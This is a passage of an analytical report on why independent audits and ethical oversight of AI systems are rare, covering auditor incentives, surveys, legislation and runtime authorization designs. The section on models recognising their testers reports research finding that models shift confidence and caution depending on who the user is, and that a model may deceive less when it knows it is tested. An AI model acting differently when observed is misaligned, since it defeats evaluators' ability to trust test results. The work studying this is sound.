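Meta's Oversight Board and the EU's notified bodies come closest to the strict sense, but both fall short. The Board judges ethical questions and publishes its reasons, but it acts months late and can compel Meta only on individual posts. A notified body can keep a product off the market, but it works mostly before sale, keeps most of its findings private and is usually paid by the provider. The Board is the better working example because the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later. Axon's board would rank below Meta's because Axon could ignore all of its advice.

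None of the arrangements in the table has fully independent funding. Only the filter clearly acts while the system is running, and the company that buys it can switch it off. The table includes no outsider who can intervene during operation and whom the company can't overrule.

### Thirty widely used agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 AI agents as of December 31, 2025. They used AI models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met their conditions. Each agent had to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be a general-purpose product that people could use without engineering skills. The product also had to be popular, or its maker had to be prominent or worth at least $1 billion.

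Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, and a second person reviewed every entry. They read documents and websites and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| No published results from the maker's own safety tests | 25 |
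| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 5 |

The three agents with documented outside tests came from only two companies, Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex). By these counts, four agents fall in between. HubSpot's agent may be one of them, since an outside firm tested its security but the results aren't public.

Even these three tests don't amount to three ethical layers. The leading developers' published evaluations concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and what a model can do on its own. Companies that sell agents to businesses mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. They also disclose the least. Two thirds of the safety fields for their agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

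Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "None found" when they could find no public information, so a "None found" entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. A company might have hired a tester under a confidentiality agreement, or described the work in a language the researchers didn't search. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four gave substantive comments.

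Still, a company whose product did well in an outside test has good reason to mention it, especially when a researcher asks. Most of the 23 agents therefore probably had no outside test, or had one whose results their makers preferred not to discuss. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it can't show how many dispute agents like the bank's have outside checks. It predates the AIUC-1 certificates of 2026 and METR's move into Anthropic.

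### Three companies behind one agent

Breeze, a product from the customer-management software company HubSpot, shows why it can be hard to say what an outsider should test. Businesses can use it to build an agent by filling in templates, without writing code. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer decides what the agent should do and which events should trigger it.

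By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but the customer can change this when building the agent. If a change in a database can trigger the agent, it can work in the background without anyone's approval. Limits on its conduct come mainly from the tools and user roles that the customer allows, not from rules about what it may say. Staufer and colleagues also list Breeze among four agents for which they found no documented way to stop a run.

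HubSpot holds compliance certificates and uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama. But it can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and those customers can't inspect the model. If the bank built its dispute agent this way, an examiner hired by HubSpot would see the platform but not the disputes, while one hired by the bank would see the disputes but not how OpenAI had trained the model. To judge whether the agent treats hotels fairly, and why, an outsider might need all three companies to cooperate, and each could reasonably say that the other two were responsible for most of the problem.

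### Nearly 3,000 large companies

The best recent survey of companies in general is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which examined what 2,972 companies around the world had disclosed about AI. When choosing the sample, the researchers favoured companies with high market values and many employees, and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers.

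Only 0.8% of the companies, or about 24, reported an external ethics advisory board for AI. About 50 times as many (40%) reported that their own board or one of its committees oversaw AI. About 9% reported controls against bias, and 2% of that group, or roughly five companies, cited a third-party audit as one of those controls.

The survey has the same weakness as the index, because its researchers relied on public disclosures and counted only what companies stated explicitly. It also uses the word "independent" loosely. It reports that 16.4% of the largest companies and 6% of the smallest had "independent AI ethics resources", but most of these can't be external boards if only 0.8% of the whole sample had one. Many are probably employees with some separation from the product teams. The sample consists mostly of big companies, which can best afford outside reviewers, so the share of all businesses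 with an external board is probably even lower.

Two other surveys from 2026 measured how confident people were that their companies could pass an audit. In Schellman (2026), 74% of 525 US professionals thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, though only 27% called its AI governance fully mature. Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders and found that 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit within 90 days. The two results are compatible, since people can expect to pass without being certain of it. Neither survey measured how many companies have had an outside audit, and both firms sell services to companies that worry about passing one.

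### What happens when the law requires an audit

Laws that require outside checks offer a rough test of why those checks are rare. If the main obstacle were technical, companies would struggle to produce audits even under threat of heavy fines.

| Legal duty | Companies considered | With an outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Usually none | 2,972 large companies | About 5 (0.2%) cite one for bias |
| New York's hiring law, with small fines and little enforcement | 267 employers advertising jobs in the city | 14 (5%) had posted one |
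| The EU's platform law, with fines of up to 6% of turnover | 25 platforms and search engines | 23 (92%) published one |

These groups differ in many ways: the platforms are among the richest companies in the world, the New York law didn't cover all 267 employers, and the first row counts only audits that companies chose to mention. But the differences in auditing are very large, and a recommender system that serves tens of millions of people is hardly easier to audit than a hiring tool.

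The European audits also had serious faults. Auditors borrowed definitions from their clients, avoided testing algorithms and sometimes confirmed only that a setting existed. So technical difficulties seem to explain much of why outside checks are poor, while commercial reasons better explain why most companies have none.

### The company that pays

In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work as factors that can compromise such an auditor.

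Auditors can have a strong incentive to be lenient even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose an audit earns $200,000 a year, and a lenient auditor has a 10% chance of losing the client after each one. The auditor can expect to do ten audits, worth $2 million. If being strict raises that chance to 40%, the auditor can expect to do only 2.5, worth $500,000. Being strict therefore costs the auditor $1.5 million in expected revenue, which favours leniency unless it carries a comparable risk of a lawsuit, a lost licence or a ruined reputation. Those risks are small when there are few agreed standards for showing that an audit was bad.

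X replaced FTI Consulting after a harsh audit, which fits this pattern, but this is only one case and X may have had other reasons.

All six kinds of arrangement have some version of the problem. The bank can cancel its filter, employers choose their bias auditors, and companies that want an AIUC-1 certificate choose their own auditors. Anthropic pays Accenture. Meta can decline to add money to the Oversight Board's trust, though it can't take back what it has already put in. METR's unpaid work for Anthropic comes closest to an exception, but Anthropic still decides whether to give METR access.

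Having a public body appoint auditors would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that an auditor appointed this way might still sell other services to the company it audits. The extra procedure could also cause delays, and private auditors may get less access than a public authority would.

Companies pay their own financial auditors, yet financial audits are routine because investors demand them and the law requires them. Payment alone therefore can't explain why independent ethical governance layers are rare. A company paying for a voluntary audit will usually want only the kind that benefits it.

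### Who gets hurt and who buys

The people an ethical layer would protect are often not the people who would pay for it. Brundage and colleagues make this point about the most advanced models, whose risks fall largely on outsiders who can do little to examine or contest them. It also applies to rejected job applicants, neighbourhoods under police drones, and the hotel. When a check finds these harms, the company takes on a new expense and gets little in return.

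This also helps explain some of the exceptions. Meta announced its Oversight Board when politicians and the public were attacking it over hate speech and censorship. The harm had begun to hurt Meta itself, at least in reputation. If that pressure has eased, Meta's reported cuts to the Board's funding are less surprising.

Buyers pay for security and compliance. In the agent index, 25 of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, while three had documented outside testing. Among the companies that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied, 18% reported assessing the effects of AI on data protection, compared with 7% for human rights and 5% for ethics more broadly. Part of that gap comes from European rules that can require data protection assessments. But no law dictated the filters that security companies have bought or the contents of AIUC-1, and both show the same preference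 for security and compliance.

Large suppliers may strengthen the preference by including safety tools in what they already sell. OpenAI, Salesforce and Zapier all offer optional guardrails with their agent builders, and customers who have these may see little reason to look for an independent product. This effect is plausible for filters, where security and AI companies have bought most of the best-known specialists, but there is little sign of it elsewhere. Bundling probably made an outside check more common when the accountants' institute paired AIUC-1 with its SOC 2 examination.

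### Secrets, lawsuits and deadlines

Companies often cite confidentiality as a reason to limit outside review, and it justifies some limits, such as a few of Anthropic's redactions. But Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to break into their systems, under contracts that control who sees what. Confidentiality is therefore a better explanation for redacted reports than for the complete lack of outside examiners.

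Fear of lawsuits has a clearer effect in New York, where some employers paid for a bias audit and then kept it private. An employer that never measures its ratios has even less to disclose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns more generally that auditors may have to keep the shortcomings they find confidential. The other cases contain no comparable evidence, though a company that avoided an audit on its lawyers' advice probably wouldn't say so.

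Competition also leaves little time for independent review. An AIUC-1 certification takes four to ten weeks, and METR published evaluations of three new Anthropic models in the 15 weeks to September 22. One team giving each model a ten-week examination before release, one after another, would have needed 30 weeks. Axon didn't wait for its own board before announcing a drone that was years from deployment. But companies also use speed as an excuse, since a leading developer can find the time when it wants to. Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

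### What an outsider can't see

Every arrangement lacks access or context. To decide whether the bank's $240 credit was fair, an examiner would need to know whether the hotel provided the room, what evidence the bank usually accepts and how it treated similar disputes. A filter has none of this information, and an auditor could get most of it only if the bank opened its records.

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant outsiders such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The obstacle is therefore partly commercial. METR learned far more about Anthropic in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because Anthropic agreed to show it more. Even with full access, an outsider would still need time to understand the records.

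AI systems also change after someone has checked them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a company updates its agent every week, and each update has a 2% chance of changing something that matters to the audit. The chance of at least one such change is 23% after 13 weeks and 65% after a year. This is a good argument for testing quarterly rather than yearly, and it also favours checks that run all the time, as filters do.

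Another difficulty is that people disagree about what is harmful, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) observes. If the bank waits to hear from the hotel before it credits the customer, honest customers wait longer for their money, and reasonable people could disagree about how long is too long. When nobody settles such a question in advance, the examiner tends to use the client's answer, as EY did with Meta's definition of "frequently". New York settled one in advance by choosing a single ratio, and the result was clear but narrow. Neither outcome shows that ethical rules are impossible to write, since Meta's Oversight Board regularly decides disputed cases and explains its reasons.

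Qualified people are scarce too. Few organisations could assemble the audit team Chiodo wants, with an expert for every development role. The EU has approved only a small number of notified bodies under the AI Act. Inexperienced auditors may also pass a system because they don't know what to look for. But part of the shortage comes from weak demand. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests that building AI can be lucrative while looking for its faults may not be, so more paying customers would probably produce more auditors.

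### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A guard model may fail in the same cases as the model it checks. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of difficult cases and an unrelated guard model misses 10% of those violations, violations go undetected in 1% of difficult cases. If the guard model has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, it misses every violation, and the rate stays at 10%.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that this is already a common problem. It objects that AI developers profit twice, from the system and from the tools that monitor it, but it provides no measurements.

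The worry about shared errors is reasonable because nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and OpenAI offers both agents and a guard model. But a company can choose a guard model from a different developer, and nine of the 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among model suppliers. Models from different developers could still share errors if they were trained on similar data. Nobody can say how large the problem is without tests of how often particular pairs of models fail together.

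### Models that recognise their testers

A model may also behave differently when it recognises the person testing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which puts the user's email address in the text the model reads.

The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities in four equal groups. The first group was well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second kept the same employers but replaced the names with invented ones. The other two were celebrities from outside AI and ordinary members of the US public. Claude did four kinds of task whose correct answers didn't depend on the user. It predicted its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

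On average the effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, the famous AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. When asked how sure it was of its choices, it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often. The invented colleagues caused smaller shifts in the same direction.

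For a few people the effects were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry.

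Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. It did not rise significantly in any model. The person who causes the largest shift can vary by model. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, it was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell came 45th.

In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning referred to the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and to a possible test in only 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user far more often. In the Askell comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning might therefore see no sign that the model had recognised the user.

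A tester may overestimate the risk if the model treats them as trustworthy and gives them more help with a dangerous request than it would give a stranger, or underestimate it if the model is more careful with them. The researchers didn't find these shifts in behaviour harmful, and most were too small to overturn a test result. Evaluators can also use accounts that look ordinary, though a model may still identify them from their files or writing style.

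Models may also recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived people less often in its tests partly because the model knew it was being tested. In Krywko's article, Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are right, so a good evaluator would want evidence from both tests and ordinary use.

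These findings matter for the quality of outside tests, but they can't be a major reason such tests are rare, because companies were going without outside checks long before Transluce published them.

### Do internal controls work better?

A company might reply that outside checks are rare because its own controls are better. Its staff can read every log, know what the system is supposed to do and can stop it immediately. Uber reports that its filter makes very few mistakes, and few outside products could match it without the same knowledge of Uber's agents.

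METR's reviews of Anthropic provide the best evidence for this view. In two of them, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. Anthropic's staff had reached that conclusion on their own, and METR relied heavily on their data to confirm it.

But METR also found a badly designed survey and a public statement that made Anthropic sound too certain, and the company's own process had corrected neither. Few companies have shown that their controls work. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Schellman found agents in production at 78% of organisations with mature governance and 22% of those with developing programmes, but those figures measure how widely agents are used, not whether they do less harm under mature governance.

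The companies with the best internal controls seem to use outsiders the most, which suggests that good internal controls don't make outsiders unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that publish the most about their own safety work, and their agents were the only ones in the index with documented outside tests. Large companies also reported more internal oversight of AI and more independent ethics resources than small ones. Money probably explains some of this, since rich companies can afford both.

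Developers' written commitments don't favour internal checks either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the commitments of leading developers and found external review more common than internal audits. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external review and 25% for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for external review, but the review it promised covered only whether it had followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. These scores describe commitments at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since gone well beyond what it had promised.

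Internal controls probably work better against harms that cost the company money, such as data leaks, fraud and broken products, because the company wants to find them. It has much less reason to look for harm to the hotel, and none of the evidence for internal controls concerns that kind of harm.

### Ranking the reasons

The table shows how many of the six kinds of arrangement each reason applies to. A kind counts if the reason applies to at least one of its examples.

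| Reason | Kinds out of six | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | 6 | Companies don't want the check |
| The examined company pays or chooses | 6 | Companies buy only what suits them, and examiners go easy |
| Outsiders lack access or context | 6 | Checks miss things |
| Systems change after the check | 4: boards, Europe, certification, evaluators | Findings go out of date |
| Ethical rules are contested | 4: filters, New York, Europe, certification | Checks are narrow |
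| Confidentiality | 3: Europe, certification, evaluators | Findings stay private |
| Buyers reward security and compliance | 2: filters, certification | Checks leave out ethics |
| Competitive speed | 2: boards, evaluators | Companies skip or rush the check |
| Too few qualified people | 2: Europe, evaluators | Checks are late or shallow |
| Fear of lawsuits | 1: New York | Companies hide or avoid the check |
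| Bundling by large suppliers | 1: filters | Independent products disappear |
| Shared blind spots | 1: filters | Two checks work like one |
| Models adapt to their testers | 1: evaluators | Results may mislead |

The count is crude because a citywide law and a board at one company count equally. It also can't separate the three reasons at the top, because they apply everywhere.

Harm to outsiders should come first among the three reasons because it would remain if the other two disappeared. Even if the bank were offered a free examiner whom it couldn't dismiss, and could easily give that examiner full access, it would still have a reason to refuse. In the earlier insurance example, hearing from merchants before crediting customers would cost the bank $100,000 a year and cut its premium by only about $30,000. An examiner who recommended this would serve the merchants well but cost the bank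 about $70,000 a year.

Payment ranks next because it affects both whether a company buys a check and how strict the check is. Access matters mostly after a company has let an examiner in. The low ranking of lawsuits is the least certain because researchers can't count audits that companies hide to avoid being sued.

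## What would make them standard

The best evidence that anyone can remove one of these obstacles concerns payment, and it comes from factories in western India.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

From 1996, the state of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were tougher than those for most AI audits. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not serve a plant for more than three consecutive years, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system as "largely corrupted". Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and some paid as little as $200. Proper measurements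 usually cost more than that, so many auditors presumably skipped some and made up the figures.

The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose half the plants at random to follow new rules, which had four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
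- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too filed fewer false reports under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

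Average pollution at the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

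The change in incentives should carry over to AI, because a strict auditor would no longer lose clients if a public body assigned the work. Repeat checks are also effective at low rates. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance that at least one of them will be revisited.

Repeat checks are harder to copy because they require two people to measure the same thing and get nearly the same answer. That is feasible for an impact ratio or for the share of disputes in which the bank heard from the merchant, but less so for whether a particular credit was fair, since two honest examiners could disagree. Random assignment would suit New York's hiring audits, which involve hundreds of employers, better than it would suit a handful of AI developers and the few evaluators qualified to examine them.

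A developer could also reasonably object to showing its secrets to an auditor it doesn't know. A limited right to reject an auditor for a stated security reason would address most of that concern, as long as the developer couldn't keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one.

### Jobs, donors and the next invitation

An auditor that takes no money from a client can still have reasons to please it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't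 address an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

METR criticised Anthropic's evidence while depending on Anthropic for access, so Bak-Coleman's conclusion that such evaluations are "clearly captured" goes too far as a general claim. But METR has a reputation and other sources of money, and a small evaluator with one large client might be less willing to criticise that client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

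Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would still depend on the company for their next invitation unless the reform took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

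### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can use the same words and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best practice of 2025, and the recommended minimum for advanced AI |
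| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take much less for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. A dangerous company could get a clean report at AAL-1 even if an AAL-2 audit would find serious problems. METR's November review of Anthropic, which used private reports and a large amount of internal data, was probably closer to AAL-2 than any review available a year earlier.

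The scale covers the safety and security practices of leading developers, but the same idea would work for the bank. At a low level, auditors would test the agent on invented disputes. At a higher level, they would examine the bank's dispute records, interview its staff and ask merchants whether the records were accurate.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If the bank switched to a new model, its certificate would lapse until someone retested the agent. This would address outdated audits better than a fixed yearly expiry date, though a company would have to report its changes honestly.

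### Supervising the auditors

Somebody has to check whether auditors do this work properly. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002. That board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. AI accreditation would have several tiers and specialities, so an expert in biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to judge a hiring tool.

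Accreditation alone does not guarantee honest audits. In Gujarat, auditors falsified results even though the regulator could revoke their licences. A new supervisor would therefore do more good by repeating a random sample of audits than by checking auditors' qualifications every two years. It would need access to the same private records as the original auditor, and AI companies would have to agree to this or be required to by law.

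Supervision can't make an audit useful if the audit measures the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, describes eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most.

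Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI governance lab, listed several necessary conditions in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Assessors need measurement standards and a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a system fails. Companies must have a duty to fix the faults, and everyone must know who is responsible for what. New York's law does fairly well on measurement and publication but fails on the duty to fix. AIUC-1 requires repairs for a certificate, but buyers don't see what the testers found. The duty to fix matters most to the hotel, because publishing a fault won't get the $240 back if the bank doesn't have to fix it.

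### An industry body like Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. By September, according to Rubio-Licht, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested instead that the main American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models.

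These plans differ mainly in who does the examining:

| Plan | Who examines the company | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Body like FINRA | The industry's own organisation | A few rich members could dominate it |
| Auditor of auditors | Private auditors, under supervision | Needs many more qualified auditors |
| Testing by rivals | Competing developers | Rivals could learn secrets or agree to go easy on each other |

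An industry body could start soon, pay salaries that attract experts, and update its tests faster than a government agency. Its members would share the cost, so no company would be its examiner's only client.

But FINRA's power comes from the law as well as from its members. US law requires most brokers to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. It also has thousands of member firms. An AI body with three equal members would lose a third of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to upset any of them. Congress would therefore need to make membership compulsory and have a public agency approve the rules. Otherwise, the proposal comes close to Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board, which stays independent only as long as the company remains interested in it.

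Testing by rivals has the opposite problem, since competitors would want to find faults. It could be a useful extra source of warnings, but a customer would have trouble telling a serious one from an attempt to delay a better product.

All three plans concentrate on the most powerful models. None would have anyone look at how the bank treats merchants.

### Making companies want the check

The comparison of publication rates in New York and the European Union suggests that serious penalties are the most reliable way to get companies audited. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in asking the US Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They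 also wanted states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

Federal law has moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals for advanced models as of December 4, none of them yet law:

| Proposal | Stage | Outside assessment | Other powers |
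|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, recently revised | Independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside developers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Government approval before release | Full licensing of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside developers | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

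All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, such as the Illinois law requiring yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act has changed on this point. Its July version aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

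OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls that draft much weaker and argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence under the draft. A requirement to hire an evaluator would then mean much less, because anyone could be one.

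The MONITOR Act would give an outsider the most power, because a company couldn't release an advanced model without permission. Whoever controls the Commerce Department would hold that power, and could use licences to reward friendly companies. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this risk by using private evaluators, but that raises the problem of who picks and pays them.

Liability instead makes harm expensive and lets companies decide how to prevent it. In the earlier insurance example, merchants recovered so little of their losses that the bank had no financial reason to hear from them before crediting customers. If merchants recovered 3.5% instead of 1%, hearing from them first would cost the bank $100,000 but cut its premium by about $106,000. A rule that made it easy for thousands of merchants to bring one claim together might raise recoveries enough.

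Liability also gives a company a reason not to look for harm. Some New York employers, for example, paid for bias audits and kept them private. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrow legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The law should protect them when they investigate, but leave the company liable for what they find. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule probably wouldn't cover the hotel's case, because it applies to developers, and an agent that credits customers quickly on the bank's instructions is doing what the bank intended.

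Government purchasing could create demand sooner than either. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits of advanced AI, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. A company that wants a large government contract can't easily refuse an audit, and it may then supply the same audited product to all its customers. But the requirement doesn't affect companies that sell nothing to governments. Public agencies also have their own interests when they deploy AI. A benefits office that wants to cut costs may not ask whether its software rejects too many honest claims, unless claimants have a say in the audit.

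### A live check, step by step

All audits happen after the money has moved. To protect the hotel in time, an outsider has to be able to block the agent's payment before it goes through. The agent's own instructions can't block an action. Better training can't either, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), though it reduces the number of bad proposals a separate control has to catch.

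Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, trace one action through such a control, in their case an email from a support agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds a credential broker, a separate service that holds the passwords so that the agent's computer has none. Applied to the hotel, with an invented rule about merchants, a combination of the two would work like this:

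1. The service identifies the agent. It relies on a digital pass that expires within minutes and reflects facts about the running software that the agent can't choose for itself.
2. The model decides to take $240 from the hotel and give it to the customer. It fills in the details and sends them to the service, because it has no password for the payment system.
3. The service compares the request with its rules. One rule requires that the merchant has had three days to reply. The service checks the dispute record and also checks whether anyone has switched the agent off.
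4. If the hotel has had its three days, the service releases the payment. If not, it refuses or sends the case to a person. It also refuses any kind of action that its rules don't mention, and tells the operator, who can then write a rule.
5. The service records the request, the decision and the version of the rule it applied. It signs the record and links it by a code to the previous one, so that a later change to either would show.
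6. An outsider checks the records with separate software, without having to trust the service.

The second step is essential because, in Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the service returns its decision to the agent, which could ignore a refusal if it also had the payment password. The sixth step matters because whoever controls both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole history and sign it again, and only someone with an earlier copy could prove that it had been changed.

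*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) offers a useful way to combine several sets of rules. Its design, AgentBound, checks the agent's permissions, the owner's written policy and a description of what the action would change, then applies the strictest result. A permission to spend $240 therefore can't override a policy that requires human approval. If a merchants' association could add its own rules, the bank couldn't cancel them by writing looser ones. The paper leaves rules from several organisations, including regulators, to future work.

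Two other designs focus on proof. *CATP* (2026) produces a signed receipt showing which policy was in force when the software allowed an action, so nobody can substitute a better one later. Mazzocchetti's *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes Aegis, which seals an "ethics policy layer" into a system when it first starts. The system must prove that each output complies, and a verified violation shuts it down. Several validators must agree before anyone can change the policy.

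| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport, as cited in *aiAuthZ* | Decisions took a median of 53 milliseconds, and 879 attacks failed under a restrictive policy |
| CATP | Worked with Claude Code and Codex, adding a median of about 85 milliseconds |
| Aegis | Its maker's trials in its own software took a median of 238 milliseconds to verify a proof |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | A few private pilots, with no measured outcomes |
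| AgentBound | A design and a plan for testing it, with no results yet |

The speeds are good enough for most business uses. The attack result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks, because a policy can stop nearly every attack by forbidding nearly everything, including a lot of legitimate work. CATP runs on the same computer as the agent, so it is a local check with good evidence, not an external one.

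These trials show that much of the engineering Sawaf's separate judgement layer would need exists, at least in prototype. But none of them tested whether people received fairer treatment, and none put an outsider in charge of the rules. In Oswal and Cadeddu's pilots, the customer writes the rules. Sawaf's layer would still need an agreement in which the bank gives up control.

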